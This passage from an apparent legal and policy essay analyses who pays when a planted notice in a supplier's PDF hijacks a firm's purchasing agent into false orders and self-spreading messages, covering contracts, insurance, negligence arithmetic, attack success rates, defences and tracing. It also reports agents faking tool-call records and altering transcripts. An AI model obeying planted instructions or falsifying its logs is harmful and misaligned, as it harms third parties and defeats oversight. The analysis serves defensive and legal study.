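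A warning reaches A but not C, who bears the loss, and this weakens any argument by makers that a clear warning should be enough. American product law doesn't generally accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that was reasonably available. A general warning that outsiders may manipulate the agent would also add little to what governments have already published, and the AI LEAD Act would not require a warning about a danger that is obvious to users. The plumber is less likely to know of the danger, but a warning useful to the plumber would name the settings to change, and a maker that can name them could usually have changed them before shipping the product.

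Safer defaults also help to divide responsibility between the maker and the deploying firm. If the agent came with a rule requiring a signature for large orders and A switched it off, A made the choice that exposed C. If there was no such rule and the plumber never opened the settings, the maker bears more of the responsibility. But a default can be too cautious. If an agent asks for approval of every $40 order, staff will soon approve everything without reading it, including an order for $300,000.

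## The case for leaving it to contracts and insurance

A court assigns the loss to A, B or the maker after the event, usually with little knowledge of how the firms work. A and B could agree beforehand how to divide it. They know what a false order would cost them, which of them can check a quotation more cheaply, and how much the trade is worth to each. They can also choose terms that suit a trade in bearings but not one in hospital drugs. American courts already use this reasoning when they refuse negligence claims over purely financial loss, partly because businesses can protect themselves by contract.

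Insurers would price the risk and police firms' precautions. A single firm might suffer one hijack in ten years, but an insurer with thousands of policyholders would see many, learn which settings lead to claims and charge less to firms that change them. One precedent is the insurer that Zachariah Allen and other mill owners founded in 1835. Allen had made his Rhode Island textile mill safer from fire but could not get a lower premium. The new insurer inspected its members' mills and refused the dangerous ones. A modern insurer could likewise refuse to cover a firm whose agent can commit up to $300,000 without a human signature.

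### What A and B might agree

The agreement would start with a list of the agents that may deal for each firm. Each firm would give each of its agents a cryptographic key for signing messages, so A could prove that the quotation came from B's agent. Signing wouldn't have stopped the notice, because B's agent did send it.

Each firm would also keep a log of what its agents read, sent and stored, and hand over the relevant part within, say, five days of an incident. A could then find out whether B planted the notice, sent it by mistake or picked it up from somebody else. The contract could also count B as careless whenever it can't produce its logs, so that A wouldn't have to prove what happened inside B.

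A notice clause might require each firm to warn the other within four hours of suspecting a hijack. The deadline has to run from suspicion because proof may take weeks. To encourage openness, the firms could agree that a warning is not an admission of fault and that a firm that warns in time owes less. The warning should go to a named person by telephone, because a hijacked agent may be reading the firm's email.

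Either firm could then suspend dealings with the other's agent without breaking the contract, and cancel recent orders that have not yet shipped. This protects A and B from each other's false orders but does nothing about the steel at C.

Finally, the contract can include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's loss. B might promise to cover whatever A has to pay others because of instructions in B's messages. If the promise applies however careful B was, B has accepted strict liability by agreement, and A needn't argue for it by analogy to reservoirs or tigers. B will want a cap in return. Suppose A buys $400,000 of bearings a year and the cap is one year's purchases. If A pays C $900,000, it recovers $400,000 from B and bears the other $500,000 itself. Courts generally won't let a firm limit its liability for its own fraud, so the cap wouldn't apply if B had planted the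 notice, but A would need B's logs to prove that B had done so.

Firms have made agreements like this before. In 1990 the American Bar Association published a model contract for companies whose computers exchanged purchase orders, with terms on signatures, acknowledgements and garbled messages. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a text for countries to adopt, is more relevant to agents. It lets the parties agree on how to decide whose act an automated message is. It also stops a firm from relying on an action if the firm knew or should have known that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it. C had no way of knowing that A didn't expect the orders, so they would probably stand.

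Technical standards for agents leave most questions of liability open. Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 so that different companies' agents could find and message one another, covers identity and message formats but not liability, which the firms have to settle themselves.

### What the providers' terms say

Few firms will have negotiated such careful terms with the company that supplies their model. Anthropic's business terms leave the customer to judge whether a model's output suits the customer's purpose, and OpenAI's are similar. In 2025 both companies' standard terms also generally capped what a customer could recover at the fees it had paid over the previous twelve months. A firm that pays $2,000 a month could therefore claim at most $24,000, less than 3% of C's loss. Anthropic adds in its terms for schools that it is "not responsible" for features that third parties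 offer through its services. A similar clause in a business contract would matter a good deal, given how well infected add-ons worked in *AgentWorm*.

Customers do sometimes win better terms. In late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. Those promises covered intellectual property and would not help A in a dispute with a supplier over unwanted fittings. But they show that providers will accept a risk when enough customers refuse to bear it themselves.

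Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what agents do. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes the draft, which Reuters saw in September 2026. Anthropic also said it is unsettled when, or whether, an agent's act binds the firm that deployed it. C's contract claim against A depends on that question.

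Anthropic filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the company expects that agents could expose it to claims for negligence, product liability and failure to warn, and considers it unsettled whether AI systems are products or services. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders, so this is not a forecast. Still, a contract with A can't settle the product-or-service question for a stranger whom A's agent injures.

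*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities. These presumably went to parties with the bargaining power to insist on them. The plumber who runs an agent on a laptop has no such power and accepts whatever terms appear on the screen. Large buyers can also impose terms on small suppliers. If A were a national retailer, it could make B, a bearings seller with a few hundred thousand dollars in the bank, sign an unlimited indemnity for hijacks, and B would be promising money it doesn't have. English law offers some protection, because a court can strike out an unreasonable exclusion of liability for negligence even between businesses. American courts are less willing to rescue a business from terms it accepted.

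### When an agent pays

Payment networks are well placed to write rules for agents, since their contracts already bind the banks and shops that use them. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. Both help shops tell a recognised agent from an unknown program. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds a signed record, called a mandate, of what the user authorised. The user can sign the final basket, or sign conditions in advance and let the agent buy whatever meets them.

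Signing the basket would probably have exposed the hijack, because somebody at A would have seen three orders for fittings that A had no use for. Conditions signed in advance might not have helped, since each order was within A's limit. The mandate would then be good evidence for C that A had authorised the spending. Google designed mandates as evidence and left the networks to decide who pays. American federal rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised, so the dispute would again depend on agency law.

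Firms seldom pay $300,000 invoices by card. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states apply to bank transfers between businesses, may be the best model for this approach. A bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent transfer. In Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth (2014), thieves used a stolen login to send $440,000 from a Missouri company's account to Cyprus. The bank had offered a setting that required two people to approve each transfer, and the company had declined it in writing. The appeals court left the loss with the company. A maker that had offered A a signature rule for large orders could ask for the same treatment.

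The bank's contract alone did not decide the outcome, though. Two years earlier, in Patco v. People's United Bank, another appeals court had found a bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable after thieves took more than $500,000 from a builder's account. Allocating losses by contract works for bank transfers partly because legislators set a minimum standard and judges enforce it.

### What insurers have done

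Most firms' general liability policies were written before anyone worried about AI agents, and may cover them simply by not mentioning them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes insurers' moves to end this "silent" cover. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can choose among three forms:

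| Form | What it removes from cover when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's note for builders, quotes the definition of generative AI in the CG 40 47 exclusion. The definition covers any "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which includes every agent built on a language model.

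These exclusions would make little difference to C, because its loss is purely financial and A's general liability policy probably would not have covered it anyway. They matter more to the man whom Ash falsely accused. "Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so if the policy contained either of the first two forms, Ash's owner would have to pay any damages without the insurer's help.

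The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. Professional-error policies often do cover financial loss. The exclusion even applies to a policyholder's failure to identify content that came from a third party's use of AI, which is close to what happened when A's agent opened B's quotation.

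In July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would use the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might prefer to cover the risk for an extra premium. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, argued that underwriters who can't exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. The law firm Fenwick sees a repeat of cyber insurance, where insurers first covered attacks because their policies didn't mention them, then excluded them and then sold separate policies.

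Insurers already sell some separate cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began selling AI liability policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links cover for agents to an audit against its own standard, which is the closest equivalent so far to Allen's mill inspections.

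However, auditors need to know what predicts a loss, and agents have very little history. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li notes that the program now called OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, changed its name twice within a week and had over 260,000 stars on GitHub by March. Insurers cannot have ten years of claims data for a product that new. Many hijacks may also never become claims, because the hijacked firm mistakes them for bad purchases.

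A deeper difficulty is that liability insurance covers only what the insured legally owes, so insurers can price the rules that courts and legislators make but can't replace them. If A legally owes C nothing, A's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to care about the $300,000 limit, however much steel C has cut. The same is true when an agent passes the notice on without harming its own firm.

### One infection, many claims

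Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance each year of a hijack that costs $900,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $9 million. If the hijacks are independent, a year with more than 20 claims will be very rare, so the insurer can charge each firm a little over $9,000 and keep some reserves. But suppose all 1,000 firms run the same agent, and one infection reaches either all of them or none. The average is still $9 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $900 million in the other, which would bankrupt it unless it had held enormous reserves or bought reinsurance.

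Real portfolios fall somewhere between the two, and nobody knows where. Firms share models, default settings and add-on marketplaces, which moves portfolios closer to the bad case. But a planted notice degrades as agents paraphrase it, and firms give their agents very different powers, so an infection that reached every policyholder would not cost each of them $900,000. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

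Cyber insurers have already faced the risk of losses that hit many policyholders at once, and have mostly responded by covering less. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its underwriters' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. Chubb sells cyber policies with separate limits for "widespread events". After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that large American companies had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. Such limits help insurers stay solvent, but can leave policyholders with little or no cover in the kind of outbreak they fear most.

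Anthropic has told investors something similar about far larger disasters. In its IPO filing, the company warns that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Sellers adds that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Hijacked purchasing agents are a much smaller danger than the weapons and runaway systems discussed in the filing. Insurers could probably cover the losses from hijacked agents in ordinary years, but would have trouble in a year with a large outbreak.

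### People who signed nothing

Contracts work best where A and B deal regularly or trade through a marketplace whose rules bind them both, but someone still has to enforce those rules. The study by Reid and colleagues excludes cases where the people behind an agent break the rules they agreed to, and A would most need its indemnity in those cases. There may be no contract at all between strangers whose agents meet on the open internet, and a contract with a shell company would be worth little.

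C can protect itself better than most outsiders because it can set terms for its own customers. It could ask for a 50% deposit on made-to-order parts. If A had paid the deposit, C's loss would have been cut to $450,000. More likely, a person at A would have seen the request for money and stopped the orders. C could also insure against customers who don't pay, though such policies generally don't pay out while the customer disputes the debt, as A does.

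The man Ash accused could not do any of this. A and B could write a clause that gives people like him a right to compensation, but they would pay for it and neither would benefit.

Motorists also injure people they have no contract with, so legislators made insurance compulsory, in Massachusetts in 1927 and in Britain in 1930. A statute could likewise require insurance for any agent that can spend more than a set amount or publish to strangers. This would work only if insurers were willing to sell the policies, and in 2026 many were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI.

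## How much care is reasonable, and how a loss would be divided

C's negligence claims depend on whether A, B or the maker could have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. To decide that, a court would need to know how much a better model, a filter or a tighter spending limit would have helped, and what each would have cost.

### What the makers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the share of attacks that succeed against their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the agent's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, hidden in material such as emails and files, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and about 3% of the time against two related models. B's quotation would be an indirect attack,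 so the higher figures are the relevant ones. The 0.05% is also less impressive because the direct attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose attacks OpenAI had already used to train GPT-5.6.

The results Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 vary far more. The security firm Gray Swan tested the model on 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Against most rival models, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within fifteen attempts.

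A coding test with a stronger, automated attacker went much worse, with 57% of attempts succeeding without special safeguards and 13% with them. The attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, conditions Anthropic considers much easier than those real attackers face. All the successes without safeguards came after a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a firm that chose the newest model for its security would sometimes have been relying on the older one. In a web-browsing test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios.

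A firm can't learn much about its own agent from a single percentage in a maker's report. In an earlier version of the coding test, about 2% of hijacking attempts succeeded with safeguards on. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke only 18. Some set-ups failed repeatedly while others withstood every attempt, and A can't tell from an average which kind it has. This is a reason to expect A to test its own agent on its own documents.

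An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single hijacking attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

### When the attacker can adapt

Testing agents against a fixed list of attacks makes them look safer than they are. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. Attacks reused unchanged succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any agent. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the text after each failure, it succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least resistant.

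Attackers found it harder to make an agent change something than to make it give a false answer. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, their success rates were 8% for changes and 41% for false answers. Placing an order is a change, so A's risk may be nearer 8%. But on 28% of tasks the attacker eventually beat all seven agents, so buying a different one would not have helped A on those tasks.

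The hardest test came from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for text that would make a model take one action unrelated to its task. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and every attempt in 66. None of the other six models withstood every attempt in more than 10 scenarios. Google had switched off the extra protections it uses for Gemini in its products, so a Gemini agent in ordinary use should do better.

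The unrelated actions in this test were mostly harmless, such as logging somebody's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because a model may refuse an obviously malicious request without being any better at ignoring instructions from strangers. An order for steel fittings also looks harmless, so this test is closer to A's case than a test in which the planted text asks for passwords.

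The results also depended on which model attacked. In the main comparison, weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 13 scenarios. So an agent that was safe enough when A bought it can become unsafe as attackers get better models, even if nothing at A changes. A firm that tested its agent only once, two years ago, would have a weak claim to have been careful.

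A real attacker would usually be noticed before making 320 attempts on A's agent. David C advises firms to log failed actions because attackers generally have to refine their text, and the failures may reveal them. But an attacker who knows which product A uses could buy a copy and practise on it first.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Restricting the agent's actions has held up better than trying to recognise malicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences. Five stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent running an older, small model, but only one, Progent, still did so once the attacker adapted. Progent checks each action against a set of permissions before the agent carries it out. Planted text may still cause the model to request a forbidden action, but Progent can then block it.

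*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results. Attacks succeeded between 0% and 58% of the time without Progent, depending on the application. With Progent, the average success rate was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for attacks adapted to defeat it. The adapted attacks all followed one handwritten template, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often.

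David C likewise recommends fixed limits on what an agent can do, and warns against products whose vendors claim they "stop" prompt injection. He likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. B has no right to order fittings on A's account, so A's agent would lose that right once it opened B's quotation. It could still compare prices and draft an order for a person to send. If the risk that remains after such measures is unacceptable, David C thinks the system may be a bad use for a language model.

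CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from. At A, the program might read five quotations, extract the prices and list the cheapest. The notice in B's PDF could supply a false price, but it couldn't add a step that orders fittings from C.

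These designs make agents less useful. CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It suits jobs that A can specify in advance, but works poorly when what happens next should depend on the incoming message, such as a supplier's request to split a delivery. So A probably could have prevented the false orders, but only by giving up some of the uses it bought the agent for.

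### Weighing the cost of a precaution

American lawyers often describe this trade-off with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk, with nobody from its crew aboard to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether its owner should have kept someone there depended on the burden of doing so, the probability of an accident and the size of the loss. For a particular precaution, the Hand formula comes to this:

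cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × loss

If the left side is smaller, a reasonable firm takes the precaution, and leaving it out is negligent.

Suppose a hijack of A's agent would cost C $900,000 and has a 4% chance of happening each year. A could introduce a permission limit that requires a person to sign for any order above $5,000. This would cost A $10,000 a year in staff time and cut the chance to 1%, reducing C's expected loss by 3% of $900,000, or $27,000 a year. Because that is more than the limit would cost, A is negligent if it does without it, even though C would bear the loss.

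The formula also limits how much care A must take. If spending another $10,000 a year would halve the remaining 1% risk, the expected saving would be only $4,500, so A could reasonably decline. C might then suffer the loss anyway and recover nothing in negligence, because A had taken reasonable care.

The 4% is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it. The makers' figures are success rates per attempt in a test, so to turn them into a yearly chance, A would need to know how many hostile files its agent will open each year. With two such files and a 2% success rate for each, the chance of at least one hijack is about 4%. With fifty, it is about 64%. Researchers have measured success rates many times, but there is no comparable count of attacks on purchasing agents.

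The exact starting risk matters less when a precaution is cheap. A's permission limit is worth $10,000 if it removes just over one percentage point of risk, so a court could find A negligent without settling whether the risk started at 4% or 10%. It would be much harder to decide whether A should have rebuilt its whole purchasing system around CaMeL. In practice, judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic and instead ask what a reasonable firm would have done.

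Each firm's precautions also affect how much the other's are worth. Suppose B compares each outgoing quotation with its price list, and this alone cuts the chance from 4% to 1%. A's limit could then save at most $9,000 a year and would no longer be worth $10,000. But A can't see whether B makes such checks. Unless a contract or other evidence gives A good reason to rely on them, it should probably assume that B doesn't.

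Suppose the maker could build the signature rule into the product as a default for $1 million, and 1,000 of its customers resemble A. Together, those customers would spend $10 million a year on signatures and avoid $27 million in expected losses. On those figures, the maker should build it in, and C would have a good argument that an agent without the rule was negligently designed.

### When nobody else takes the precaution

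A might answer that other firms let their agents order without a signature too. Judge Hand rejected this kind of defence in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, their captains would have heard the forecast and taken shelter, but tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful and affordable device.

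Custom is evidence of what care is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. Judging by *AgentWorm*'s sample, few OpenClaw users switch on the sealed container. That would not excuse a business that left it off if using it was little burden and the danger was known. Custom tends to hurt a firm more than it helps, because a firm that skips a precaution all its competitors take will find it hard to explain why.

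The Frontier Model Forum's brief, one of the better accounts of industry practice, recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, running it in a sandbox, and asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. Add-ons from outside a vetted directory can be tested in a sandbox before they touch real data. Much of the brief describes what "some developers" do, and it calls these practices an early foundation, so C could not present them as a settled custom. But C could use the brief to show that the precautions were known and available, which is most of what it must show under The T.J. Hooper. The Forum's members are large AI developers, however, and a court might take into account their interest in how much of the work falls to customers.

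Doctors are a partial exception, because American courts have traditionally judged them by the customary practice of their profession, though many states have moved away from this. If legislators adopted Musser's proposal to treat software developers as professionals, makers might have a stronger defence when they followed customary practice.

### Dividing the $900,000

More than one firm may have been careless. Suppose B's engineers left the test notice where its agent could pick it up, A had no permission limit, and the maker sold the agent without a signature rule. Suppose too that C has overcome the rule against recovering purely financial loss. A court might then divide the loss according to fault, with B responsible for 60% ($540,000), A for 30% ($270,000) and the maker for 10% ($90,000). These shares are only an illustration.

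If all three firms can pay, C recovers everything. The rule for dividing the loss matters when one of them can't. Under proportionate liability, each firm pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, C can collect the full amount from any of them, and that firm must then seek contributions from the others. Some states divide a bankrupt firm's share among the others in proportion to their fault, and the table follows that practice.

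| If B is insolvent | A bears | The maker bears | C recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $270,000 | $90,000 | $360,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $675,000 | $225,000 | $900,000 |

American states differ on whether one defendant can be made to pay another's share. California generally keeps joint liability for a victim's financial losses. Texas generally limits a defendant's liability to its own share unless it bears more than half the fault. With these shares, C could recover $900,000 in California and $360,000 in Texas.

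Joint liability is better for C, which did nothing to cause the hijack and couldn't choose whom A dealt with. But it encourages victims to pursue whichever defendant has money. If the deploying firm were the plumber with a laptop, and both the plumber and B went bankrupt, the maker would pay $900,000 despite being only a tenth at fault. Makers would pass that cost on to all their customers or stop selling to small ones. Proportionate liability protects the maker from this, but C then loses whatever share is owed by insolvent firms it never chose to deal with.

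A proportionate rule works worst when B planted the notice on purpose. A jury might then put 95% of the fault on B, and C could collect only $45,000 from A, even though A needed a limit precisely because outsiders might plant instructions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), someone who carelessly fails to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Where courts follow this rule, A could owe the full $900,000 if B acted deliberately but only $270,000 if B made a mistake, although A did the same thing in both cases.

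A court could also reduce C's award by assigning C part of the fault, if it decided that a reasonable workshop would have telephoned A before cutting steel for three unusual orders. None of this arithmetic applies if the orders bind A as a contract.

### Counting the hijacks that follow

The calculation so far covers one hijack and one victim, but A's agent also sent the notice to forty suppliers. Epidemiologists measure spread with R, the average number of others that each case infects. If ten of the forty suppliers run agents, and each agent has an 8% chance of obeying the notice and passing it on, R is 10 × 0.08, or 0.8.

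A's hijack leads on average to 0.8 further hijacks. Those lead to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the total, including A's own, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R at 0.8, one hijack leads to five in total, and with R at 0.9 it leads to ten. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the infection can keep growing until it runs short of new agents to infect. A modest improvement in defences can therefore prevent many hijacks when R is close to 1. Halving each agent's chance of obeying, from 8% to 4%, cuts R from 0.8 to 0.4 and the total from five hijacks to about 1.7.

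R is an average and would differ greatly between networks. An agent that deals with thousands of firms through a marketplace could infect many more firms than A's agent does. The success rates in *AgentWorm*'s trials would put R well above 1 for a firm with ten such contacts, though the notice would probably weaken as agents reworded it.

Suppose each hijacked agent costs a third party $900,000, and A can buy a defence that cuts the yearly chance of its agent being hijacked from 4% to 1%. If A counts only the harm its own agent would do, the defence is worth $27,000 a year. If each hijack leads to five hijacks in total, including the first, the defence is worth $135,000 a year. A firm that pays only for its own agent's harm would refuse to spend $60,000 a year on the defence, even though it would prevent more than twice that in expected losses.

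Limiting the permissions of A's agent does not solve this problem, because the agent would still be an "asymptomatic carrier" that can pass malicious instructions to other agents without doing harm itself. A firm could take all the care the Hand formula requires to protect its own victims and still endanger everyone its agent writes to.

Making A pay for the harm done by the agents it infects directly would raise the defence's value to A to 1.8 × $27,000, or $48,600. That is still less than the $60,000 the defence costs, so A would not buy it. To give A the right incentive, a court would have to hold it liable for infections several firms down the chain. Courts are reluctant to extend liability that far, and nobody could prove the chain without records from every firm along it.

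## Tracing the source and telling those affected

Records that could prove such a chain often exist, but no single firm holds them all. C has three orders from A's account. A has B's PDF and its own agent's log. The company that hosts A's model has the text of everything the agent read, filed under A's account, but can't see what happened at C. B has matching records for its own agent, if it kept them.

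C at least knows that the orders came from A. Suppose instead that the notice had told A's agent to flood a parts retailer's website with requests. The retailer would see traffic from a rented server, with nothing linking it to A. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the missing step "agent attribution", or working out from an agent's behaviour whose account is running it. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

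Finding the source doesn't guarantee access to its records. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its agents had done, but The Next Web reported that, as of late July, no regulator had ordered OpenAI to disclose anything. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company still hadn't released its logs and had given hand-picked investigators only six days of supervised access. He also said those investigators had found agents faking records of their tool calls and trying to alter transcripts. A log that an agent can write to is weak evidence of what the agent did, so a copy held by a separate model provider would be better evidence for C than A's own log.

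### A marked page and a search of the logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves of the evidence. If the retailer complains to a police unit, a platform's abuse team or another authority that model providers have agreed to deal with, the tracing takes four steps.

1. The authority puts a unique code, such as a made-up part number, on a page that the agent is about to read.
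2. It notes when the agent reads the page, say at 10:42, and sends the code to every participating model provider with a time window of a few minutes.
3. Each provider searches the text that its customers' agents sent to its models during that window.
4. The provider that finds the code knows which session read the page, and that the session belongs to A's account. It can warn A, suspend the account or pass the result to the authority.

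The search takes little work because the window is short, and the authority never sees other customers' text. Firms also don't have to register their agents in advance.

A plain code is enough when the firm running the agent isn't hiding, and A isn't. In tests without filtering, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had placed in a conversation or a server's response. Ordinary software sometimes strips a code out before the model sees it, for example by summarising a web page. Even with such filtering, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time.

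A malicious operator can reword everything its agent reads, which destroys such codes. The authority traces these operators with markers of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, a topic or the layout of a page. It secretly picks several markers from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The results in the table are for five markers, and a match required at least three of them in conversations and four in the other settings.

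| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after the operator rewrote every marker on the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Wrong matches are a serious problem. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the window, an error rate of 1.5% would flag 150 innocent ones. A stricter setting, requiring six of nine markers to match, would flag about 20 innocent ones, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The flagged conversations are candidates for people to review and would be a poor basis for suspending anyone automatically.

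The tests were also fairly small and artificial. A language model wrote the conversations, and the error rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. The method can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on its own machines. It also fails if the provider keeps no logs, and some business customers negotiate for no logging. Finally, the authority has to place its marker where the agent will read it, which is impossible if the agent has finished its work and never returns.

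In a hijack, the search leads only to A. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the account identifies the firm running the agent, although the outsider who planted the instructions is the more direct cause. Someone would still have to read A's session to learn that the instructions came from B.

The notice itself might help with that, because its text is already distinctive. Model providers could search for it as they would for a planted code and find other accounts whose agents had read it, possibly including B's and some of the forty suppliers'. Chocron and colleagues didn't test this. The search would have to cover weeks instead of minutes, and exact matching would miss copies that agents reworded. But the search could produce a list of firms to warn even if A kept no record of where its agent sent the notice.

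### Giving agents an identity in advance

The alternative is to give agents a standing identity, so that nobody has to investigate from scratch. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes logs that would trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who gave that agent authority. The project would mostly adapt login standards that firms already use.

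This would help A reconstruct what its own agent did, but would help C and the suppliers less. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. US federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, an official acknowledged in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

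China has designed a national scheme, described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* by He, Shan and colleagues (2026), whose organisations are involved in it. They first object to the usual approach, in which every agent shows who owns it. Online platforms have a record of exploiting what they know about people, so an individual or small business may have good reason not to reveal its name to every site its agent visits. The plumber's agent, for example, might get worse prices from a supplier that could look up the plumber's past purchases.

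The Chinese design splits the knowledge of who is behind an agent between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and gives the State Information Center a reference number without the name. The center links that number to the agent's cryptographic key and issues a credential. The agent can then prove to a website that a verified person stands behind it, without revealing who. To trace the agent, a legal authority has to obtain the number from the center and then the name from the ministry.

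He and colleagues concede that the protection is organisational, not mathematical, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. The center can also tell which agents belong to the same unnamed person. Registration is voluntary, and the designers planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. Companies go through the business register instead, where their details are mostly public anyway, so the privacy objection is much stronger for an individual than for a company like A.

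They also predict that countries with independent courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so a source firm abroad could stay out of reach. A worldwide scheme would not have stopped the notice, and neither would the signing keys that A and B might agree on by contract. But if the scheme made agents sign each message, every firm in the chain would have proof of who had sent it the notice. Tracing would still stop at the first sender without a registered agent.

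### Who has to report what

Once A suspects a hijack, the law determines whom it must tell. The table covers the main European and American reporting duties as of early December 2026, including some not yet in effect. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | About what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
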